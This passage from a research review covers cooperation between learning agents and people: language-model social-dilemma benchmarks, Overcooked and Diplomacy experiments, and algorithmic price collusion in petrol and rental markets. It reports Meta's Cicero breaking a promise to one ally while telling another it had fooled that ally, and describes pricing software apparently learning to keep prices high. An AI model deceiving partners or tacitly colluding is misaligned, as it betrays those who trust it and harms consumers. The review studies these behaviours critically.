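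Moral rewards can also make an agent vulnerable to exploitation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but may have made models easier for selfish agents to exploit. The agents trained on summed reward in Trust-and-Split are a clear example of this vulnerability, since a sum of payoffs is a utilitarian reward. A rule against defecting on cooperators would still let an agent retaliate against greedy players.

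Language models can learn moral behaviour in games without reinforcement learning. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best decisions for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those decisions. Because the developer works out the right answers in advance, the model doesn't have to discover a strategy from its payoffs and has less opportunity to discover an unwanted one. This method only works where the developer can calculate good decisions, which is much harder in open-ended negotiation.

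### Models tested without training on the game

Most studies of language models in social dilemmas present a game to a finished model and record its choices. Its choices reflect the text it learned from, imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning on human ratings and often more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Two models usually differ in all of these, and the prompt also affects their choices. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to train copies of one model in different ways and give them the same prompts. The studies below do not do this, but they show how models behave and how much that depends on the situation.

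*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios. A language model generated these from a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the payoff structure of a simple two-player game. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. The table shows how often some of the models made the choice with the highest total payoff.

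| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash mostly followed its own incentives, defecting where defection gave it a higher payoff and cooperating where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. Caution about the other player is a more likely reason than greed for the low stag-hunt scores of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator in that game.

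GPT-4o was more cooperative than the newer GPT-5.2 in both games. This comparison cannot show whether the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to train reasoning caused the difference, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less cooperation in *CoopEval*. They tested six recent models, large and small, with and without reasoning, in four social dilemmas. Every model always defected when the games were played only once. The difference from *GT-HarmBench* may come largely from how the games were presented. Cobben and colleagues embedded the payoffs in stories about weapons, elections and medicine, where restraint sounds like the responsible choice, while Tewolde and colleagues used abstract games and gave the models selfish goals.

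Reasoning models have also contributed less in public goods games. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute. Contributions grow by half and are split equally among all three players, so a player who contributes gets back 0.5, a loss of 0.5, while the group gains 0.5. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a different public goods game, in which players could join an institution that punishes free-riders. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than traditional language models, which almost never did. They also joined the institution less and earned less overall.

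Reasoning models may keep their money because they work out that doing so earns them more. Reinforcement learning may also have taught them to pursue whatever goal a task sets, or the developers may have trained them on different instruction-following data. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. The non-reasoning models in *CoopEval* also defected, so the pattern does not hold everywhere.

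### Cooperation as a default

A model may cooperate without responding to the payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with five production models. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

Players who split the target equally contribute 20 units each and keep 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing nothing is therefore better for the group when p is below 0.5, and meeting the target is better when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.1, for example, each player keeps 36 units on average if nobody contributes.

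Four of the models contributed close to 20 units at every positive level of risk. Some even contributed when there was no risk and the money disappeared. Most models changed this behavior when they were told that only the player's own final payoff mattered, as these average contributions at zero risk show.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt with a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
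| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

The selfish prompt also differed from the original in its wording, but neutral wording without the selfish goal had little effect on most models. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly, but their contributions under the original prompt barely changed with the risk. These are the cheaper models that companies might use to run many agents, so stronger models could behave differently.

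Small differences between such habits can affect whether a mixed group succeeds. Qwen3-235B usually stopped contributing in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent met it in only 11 of 30 games.

These results suggest that the cooperation Qwen, Llama and Gemma models showed at first in the prisoner's dilemma training experiments may have been a similar default rather than reciprocity. If so, reinforcement learning replaced a habit with a response to payoffs, and under independent learning that response was greedy. Researchers could check this by testing how the models respond to defectors and to different payoffs before reinforcement learning.

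### Rules that make cooperation pay

Developers can also change the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, providing a mediator and allowing contracts. They proved that each can sustain outcomes that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game.

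In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their move to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the co-player delegates, a player gets 2 for delegating and 1 for defecting. If the co-player defects, either choice gives 1, and if the co-player cooperates without delegating, either gives 3. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and doesn't have to trust the co-player.

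A contract can require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2, which leaves the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the co-player does.

Cooperation in repeated games fell sharply when co-players varied. Contracts and mediation were the most effective ways to increase cooperation in the experiments, and Cobben and colleagues also found that mediation worked best among the interventions they tried. But contracts and mediators need someone to enforce them, and the experiments assumed that someone would.

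Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, and cooperation increased under their mechanisms. Like reinforcement learning, this process favours behaviour that earns higher payoffs, but it selects among existing models instead of changing them. The outcome depends on the rules and on whom an agent competes with. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations of only six agents, selection favoured the model that contributed least. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, the selected models met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

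Another approach is to let agents read each other's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that played for them and could read the co-player's program. This makes cooperation possible even in a single round. For example, a program could cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against any other program. Two such programs earn 3 each in the 5/3/1/0 game, and a player who submits a different program faces defection and earns at most 1.

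Models can analyse such programs fairly well. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperator for ten rounds, even after the researchers removed descriptive class names and comments. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents rewrite their programs over ten repetitions, the programs read the co-player's code less and relied more on its past moves.

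Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used prompts to create cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents, all running on the model Kimi K2. In a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type displaced the others. The agents were given their goals as instructions and were not trained on the games, so the results provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning would produce. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other still failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

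## Experiments with human partners

Unlike the programs in the previous tests, people learn a partner's habits within minutes, bring conventions from outside the game, and may treat a machine worse than they would treat a person. Researchers have tested agents with people in repeated games, a cooking game, the board game Diplomacy, and games about sharing money.

### Repeated games with and without messages

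Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, began by comparing 25 algorithms across the 144 types of two-player, two-action game. Versions of tit-for-tat and Pavlov did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set. S++ performed best overall. It chooses among ready-made strategies called experts. Some experts propose a particular division of the payoffs and punish a co-player that departs from it. One guards against the worst case, and another is an ordinary reinforcement learner.

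S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently treats as achievable, and considers only experts that could reach it. After following one expert for several rounds and averaging a payoff of R, it updates the level:

aspiration ← w × aspiration + (1 − w) × R

Suppose w is 0.9 and S++ starts the 5/3/1/0 game with an aspiration of 4, which it could reach only by exploiting its co-player. If the co-player resists and both defect, R is 1, and the aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. S++ can now choose an expert that offers mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 a round. When two copies of S++ played chicken, each began with a bullying strategy and then switched to a fair one.

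S++ did much worse with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently, so the algorithm was not the only problem.

Crandall's team then added cheap talk, which let both players send messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages were not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs. The new version of the algorithm, S#, announced its current expert's planned moves and favoured experts that fitted its partner's latest proposal. Across three studies, 220 participants played 472 games.

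The final study had 66 participants and used the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a game called Alternator. Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both pairings. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, and without messages they cooperated about as often as pairs of people did with messages.

Crandall and colleagues trace this gap to two human habits. Many participants defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share broke promises. S# usually did what it had announced and rarely abandoned established cooperation. The researchers estimate that if people had done the same, pairs of them would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

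S#'s designers supplied both its experts and its list of messages, so its success is weak evidence that reinforcement learning would produce such behaviour without that help. The interface also hid whether partners were human, and many participants could not tell, so the study doesn't show how people treat a partner they know is a machine.

### Why self-play agents make poor cooks

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied a simpler problem, in which the person and the agent have the same goal. They based their test on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery, so this common-payoff game tests coordination but not how an agent handles a conflict of interest.

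Self-play can succeed against people in chess but fail with them in a cooperative cooking game because an opponent's mistakes help the agent, while a partner's mistakes can hurt it. In a zero-sum game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply. For example, it might choose a move that guarantees it 3 points and get 7 if the person makes a mistake. In a common-payoff game, the agent expects its partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points. If the person chooses differently, both may get 1, the worst result in the game.

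Self-play agents can coordinate poorly with a person even when the person makes no mistake. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the task and repeatedly collided with people going the other way, until the person switched to the agent's direction. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of two pots and waited there for soup while the person filled the other.

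Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paired each with one of three types of agent in five kitchens. One type had trained by self-play, another in a population of agents, and the third with a program that imitated recorded human games. This third, human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

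The published test statistic implies that the type of agent explained about 5% of the variation in reward that remained after accounting for the kitchen and the player's position. The advantage was larger in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think real people reduced it by learning to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation program could not do.

### Training with a varied population

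The human-aware agent may have succeeded only because the imitation program it trained with behaved erratically and so exposed it to more situations. Carroll's team thought this unlikely, but a later experiment made it more plausible.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Because the agents started from different random seeds, they could settle on different habits, such as which way to walk around the ring. The researchers saved three versions of each agent: one before training, one that had reached half its final reward, and one at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. The policies of these partners were frozen, so the new agent had to adapt to their different habits and levels of skill.

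In a test of this method, Fictitious Co-Play, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the three alternatives, and participants preferred it as a partner. The table gives the share of the remaining variation in deliveries that each comparison explains, calculated from the published test statistics.

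| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Agent trained with an imitation of people | 3% |
| Agents trained together in a population | 4% |
| Self-play agent | 8% |
| Fictitious Co-Play without the half-trained and untrained partners | 21% |

The last comparison is the most informative because it shows that most of the benefit depended on practice with unskilled partners, and that using different random seeds was not enough. Many of the human participants were also unskilled and often stood still, which a fully trained self-play agent seldom does.

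The win over the human-aware agent doesn't prove that human data are unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data for the imitation program. A later study, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), trained a model that generates new simulated partners. The method did better with real people than Fictitious Co-Play and two similar methods, and it did best when it also used human data.

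The same study shows that gaps in a simulated population can limit an agent trained with it. In one kitchen, the soups could contain tomatoes, but none of the partners in one population had learned to use them. An agent trained with that population never learned to use them either, and it worked poorly with people. Adding the generative model helped a little but could not supply the missing strategy.

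People may also have preferences that the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits but all pursued the same reward, so it never had to learn to infer what a partner wanted.

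In some kitchens, AI agents can coordinate with people as well as a skilled person can. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. People scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only one of the four agents beat that score. That agent had trained with partners chosen for their different conventions. The result needs repeating because the study had so few participants and the p-value was 0.045.

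### Diplomacy and the problem of foreign conventions

Diplomacy adds conflict between players. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player with 18 wins outright. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and a player who gets no help will rarely win. But only one player can win, so every alliance works against some other player, and allies have reason to attack each other eventually.

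If nobody wins, a common scoring rule divides the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all the squares. Four survivors with 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres would score 33%, 33%, 21% and 12%. The average over all seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, worked on the version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full game it did well only with copies of itself. Self-play can produce a huge number of conventions about whom to support and what a move signals, of which people use only a few.

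Even when researchers first trained an agent to imitate people, its moves drifted away from human ones during the ordinary self-play that followed. The reward did not favour human conventions over others that worked equally well when the agent played with copies of itself.

Human-regularised learning adds a penalty for moving away from human play. An imitation policy τ, trained on recorded games, gives the probability that a person would choose each action. With u as the player's ordinary expected payoff, its new objective is

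u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

The sum runs over all actions a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy π equals τ and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and action a is worth Q(a), the best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to

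τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, and that B would raise the agent's expected score by 0.05. The agent chooses B about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1, 94% with λ = 0.01, and almost always with λ = 0.0001. If A and B are equally good, the exponential terms cancel and the agent copies the human frequencies whatever λ is. The agent therefore follows human habits when choosing between conventions that work equally well, and departs from them only where it expects to gain.

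Bakhtin's team also allowed for differences between players. During planning, their agent, Diplodocus, models each player's λ as drawn from a range of values, so that some players follow human habits closely and others focus more on their score. It chooses its own move with a very low λ, which lets it play more strongly while still predicting that the others will play like people. It learns the value of positions through self-play under these assumptions, so its estimates reflect how people are likely to continue.

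The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Player | Training | Average score | Rank by Elo |
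|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-regularised, stronger penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-regularised, weaker penalty | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Diplodocus clearly beat the 14.3% average, while DORA fell short of it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

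An agent could earn a high score through better tactics, or by using allies and then attacking them, so the score doesn't show how much of the success came from cooperation. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with. Their choices are some evidence of cooperation, but they are the opinions of three people, and the study did not report whether Diplodocus's allies ended up better off.

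### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Later in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an agent for the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how Cicero combined human-regularised planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. The planner first chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and the language model then wrote a message to fit them. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or likely to harm Cicero's position.

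Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Meta described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. Its design gives some reason to expect this, because a message based on the moves Cicero currently plans is sincere when sent. However, Cicero can still break its word if it later finds a better plan.

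Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute Meta's description of Cicero using Cicero's own games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support there and told Germany that England had been fooled. Cicero made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England, so a change of plan can't explain the deception. Deception is legal in Diplomacy and human players expect it, but Meta had tried to build an honest agent, and training it on truthful messages was not enough.

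Cicero's skill at cooperation is also in doubt. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, but its ability to persuade and deceive them was limited. The researchers concluded that it won mainly through strategy. If so, its league results are better evidence of its planning than of its ability to build alliances through conversation.

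### Agents that manage a group

In another line of work, the agent sets the conditions of a game that only people play. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) used an investment game in which each person could keep an endowment or put it into a shared fund that grew. The agent decided how to divide the fund and was trained to produce a rule that most people would vote for.

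The rule for dividing the fund strongly affects the incentive to contribute. Suppose four people play and contributions grow by 60%. If the fund is split equally, a person who contributes 10 gets back only 4 of the resulting 16. If it is split in proportion to contributions, that person gets back all 16. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 article on this work, reports that people who start with equal endowments quickly learn to contribute everything under the proportional rule, while contributions fall steeply under equal shares.

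When endowments are unequal, the proportional rule widens the gap because richer players can contribute more and so receive more. The poorer majority dislikes this rule. Equal shares please the majority but discourage the richest player from contributing. The agent learned a compromise that reduced the initial inequality and penalised people who contributed little. Voters preferred it to the human-designed alternatives.

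*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to a shared resource that can run out. A manager allocates the resource to people, who can return some of it with interest or keep everything. The researchers trained neural networks to behave like human players, then trained the manager on this simulated group to maximise the players' total return. When real people took part, the trained manager encouraged contributions that kept the resource going.

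In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner that recommends which members of a group should be connected. People played a cooperation game for real money with the people they were connected to. By the end, the average cooperation rate was 77.7% in the 13 groups with the planner (208 people) and 42.8% in the 11 groups with fixed connections (176 people).

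The learned planner moved defectors into small, cooperative neighbourhoods, where they tended to start cooperating, whereas earlier methods had isolated them from cooperators. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find ways to increase cooperation among people. It doesn't show that an agent with its own interests would cooperate with people, because the researchers rewarded these agents for results that benefited the group or won its votes.

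Researchers have also used laboratory markets to test for collusion. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2023), Normann and Sternberg replaced one of three human sellers with an algorithm based on tit-for-tat. Prices were significantly higher than in all-human markets, although the seller using the algorithm earned less than its rivals. In markets with four sellers, the algorithm made no significant difference. The algorithm followed a hand-written rule, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival that reciprocates, but not whether a learning algorithm would learn to reciprocate.

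### When people know that the partner is a machine

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a 2020 paper, cites earlier studies in which people were more likely to lie to or cheat a machine than a person, and less likely to cooperate with the machine in prisoner's dilemmas. Researchers call this loss of cooperation the machine penalty.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether language models could avoid this penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and in every round both players sent two messages before choosing. The partners were either other students or agents running on GPT-4, an old model by 2026. Prompts told each agent to be cooperative, selfish, or fair with a slight preference for its own interest.

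Half the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. The table shows, in standard deviations, how their cooperation with each type of agent differed from cooperation between students.

| Agent's character | Difference in students' cooperation |
|---|---|
| Fair | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Cooperative | −0.52 |
| Selfish | −0.97 |

Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though these agents almost always cooperated. Some students saw them as easy to exploit, much as selfish programs exploited unconditional cooperators in earlier experiments. Fair agents mostly cooperated but sometimes defected. According to their written reasoning, they usually defected to avoid risk or an unequal result.

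The finding for fair agents is encouraging but less precise than the title suggests. With 144 students in each condition, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.34 to 0.12, so a modest penalty may remain. Although cooperation rates were similar, students agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with each other, and broke those agreements more often.

Wang and colleagues also report that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, which they describe as a correlation. The result doesn't show that breaking promises made students cooperate more, because the analysis combined all three characters, which also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated. A direct test would compare agents that differ only in how often they break promises.

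The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines, and the main results were the same for them. Earlier work had found that hiding a machine's identity increased cooperation, but it also meant deceiving people. The new result suggests that an agent's behaviour can matter more than whether people are told it is a machine, at least when the two sides can talk.

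The penalty seems harder to avoid without conversation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, published in 2025, covered five games involving trust, cooperation, coordination and bargaining over how to divide a sum of money. In all five, people who knew that an AI would make their partner's decision made choices that led to lower payoffs than the choices of people whose partner decided in person.

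The penalty also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, another 2025 study, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Participants played a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating, against either a person or an AI agent. Americans cooperated less with the AI agent than with a person, but Japanese participants treated both alike. Wang's results come from Chinese students, so they may not hold for people elsewhere.

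### Small stakes, short meetings and a powerless partner

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. In the Fictitious Co-Play study, people earned 10 cents a dish, and their earnings averaged $10.74 for half an hour. The students in Wang's study averaged 63 yuan, or about $9. The Diplomacy players received an hourly wage that did not depend on their score, because the organisers wanted to discourage cheating. People may be more careful about whom they trust when a mistake could mean losing a job or their savings.

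The sessions were also short. An Overcooked game lasted a minute, and even a Diplomacy game took only a few hours. Wang's students never knowingly met the same partner twice. Such sessions can show whether a person and an agent coordinate quickly, but not whether their cooperation would last through months of contact, when people could discover the agent's weaknesses and the agent could learn theirs.

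The agents that played as partners also had no power over anyone outside the game. A participant who defected risked a few points and could leave at the end whatever the agent did. The managing agents had more authority, but only over connections and payments within the experiment. None of these studies tested how an agent treats people who depend on it and cannot retaliate.

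## Learning systems observed in the real world

Researchers who study pricing software in commercial use can rarely see the algorithm, its reward or its training, and have to infer them from the prices. Petrol stations suit this kind of study because they change their prices often and some governments publish every change.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change to a public authority in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

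The reports don't show whether a person or a program chose the price, so the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, describe looking for changes in four measures: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to competitors, the response to crude oil shocks, and the response to local weather. For each station, they found the week in which each measure changed most sharply, and they classified the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

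In an invented example, a station would count as an adopter if it went from four price changes a day to nine in mid-June 2017 and began responding to a neighbour's price cuts within minutes instead of hours in early July. A station that had only started to change its prices more often would not count. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the vendors' account of when the software spread.

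Stations that buy the software may also differ from others in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would adopt it. A headquarters that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whoever manages them. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%.

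Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had competitors, which suggests that competition weakened. Software could also raise margins by predicting demand better, but that should help stations with no local competitor too.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) explained in a draft of the paper that markets with two stations allow a sharper test, because the competitors are either two people, a person and an algorithm, or two algorithms. Margins did not change where only one station had adopted a pricing algorithm. Where both had, margins were 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, higher than where neither had. The published version reports the same pattern for markets with two or three stations, and Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% where every station had adopted one.

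The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four. It classified 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average margin increase of 9%, compared with 15% in the later version. The average effect therefore depends a good deal on how researchers infer adoption, but the estimate for markets with full adoption barely changed.

According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but there was no comparable change in how they responded to price increases. Assad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the algorithms learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

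### Other explanations for the German result

The delay is the best evidence of learning, because a fixed rule would normally take effect at once. But owners may have checked the software's prices by hand at first and given it control gradually, or the vendors may have changed their products. A year is also short for the algorithms that researchers have simulated. Even Frick's deep learning agents would have needed almost six years if they changed prices once an hour. Commercial software may learn faster because, as Clark and Ershov explain, it first trains on past prices, sales and costs.

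Clark and Ershov expect many of these products to use reinforcement learning, but their evidence is the vendors' promotional material, which gives little detail. Without access to a station's policy, researchers can't calculate the best response to it, a test that most simulated pricing firms failed. An immediate price cut could be a punishment the software learned or a price-matching rule a programmer wrote. Shell, one of the two largest brands, had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, before the software spread.

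Another weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption partly from faster responses to competitors, which are also part of the behaviour they want to explain. Two managers who began to watch each other closely might therefore look like two adopters, though the oil and weather signs reduce this risk. Using brand-wide adoption also assumes that a headquarters affects margins only through the software, so it would mislead if the brand changed its general pricing policy at the same time.

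Competing stations may also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If both stations in a market used it, the higher margins could come from one program advising both, rather than from two separate learners reaching cooperation. Clark and Ershov could not see which product a station used, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms involved.

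The German data are therefore good evidence that margins rise when competitors all adopt pricing software, but much weaker evidence that independent reinforcement learners learned to collude on their own.

### Repricing in online shops

By 2015, a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers already used automated pricing tools, according to research that Bertrand and colleagues cite. Lee cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without communicating. These patterns don't prove that the tools learned to collude, because a seller can instruct a tool how to respond to rivals' prices.

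Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. They then showed in a model that simple algorithms of this kind, which follow fixed rules, can raise prices even when each firm competes for its own profit without colluding.

A small example shows how. Take the market from the earlier example of misestimated demand, where production costs nothing and each of two firms sells

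6 − 2 × own price + rival's price

At the competitive price of 2, each firm earns 8. Suppose one firm's software resets its price every hour to whatever earns most against the rival's current price, while the rival changes its price once a week. The fast firm's best reply to a price p is (6 + p)/4, so it raises its price by 0.25 whenever the slow firm raises its own by 1. The slow firm therefore loses fewer customers when it raises its price than it would if the fast firm's price stayed fixed. It does best at about 2.14, and the fast firm replies with about 2.04.

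| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Either firm, when both set prices together | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Slow firm | 2.14 | 8.04 |
| Fast firm | 2.04 | 8.29 |

Customers pay more, although neither firm has learned anything or threatened to punish the other.

In another paper, Brown and MacKay show that a firm with a faster algorithm can push prices up substantially even when its rival maximises short-run profit and cannot collude. In their simulations, prices rose quickly when the rival used a simple learning process. The mechanism resembles extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. They also find the result can be worse for consumers than collusion.

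These models predict that one fast firm is enough to raise prices, but German margins rose only when every station adopted, so speed alone is a poor explanation for the German result. The comparison is imperfect because petrol stations often changed their prices several times a day anyway, so adopters may have been only slightly faster.

### One vendor for many competitors

Competitors that use the same software don't have to learn to cooperate, because the vendor can recommend high prices to all of them. The best-known case is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that it used landlords' private data to set rents and made it hard for property managers to depart from its recommendations. *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (McGlinchy, 2026) reports that a 2025 settlement required the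 company to stop collecting landlords' private rental data. In June 2026 several states were still pursuing cases against RealPage and property managers, according to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026).

The government's complaint described a landlord whose rents rose 25% within a year of adopting the software. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) quotes a RealPage executive on the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." Neither example shows how much rents would have risen without the software, and RealPage, which sells it, has reason to credit it with higher prices.

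In a similar case in Brazil, a pricing program called Aprix used each petrol station's costs and sales, along with competitors' public prices, to recommend a daily price, which the station's manager had to approve. Oliveira Neto (2026), in *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?*, describes a sales brochure that explained the prisoner's dilemma to station owners, and webinars that warned them that price cuts would provoke retaliation. People were therefore teaching station owners the logic of cooperation, regardless of what the algorithm had learned.

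Economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, compared weekly prices from 2015 to 2022 at client stations with those at other stations in the same municipalities. They estimated that adoption was associated with petrol prices about 0.5% to 0.8% higher, but warned that other factors could explain the difference. They also did not know when stations had adopted the software, so they used early 2020 as an approximate date.

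Most of the pump price covers costs, so a small price increase can raise the margin by a large percentage. In the German draft, an average price increase of 0.6 cents per litre accompanied a margin increase of about 9%. The Brazilian comparison could understate the software's effect if nearby stations without it raised their prices in response.

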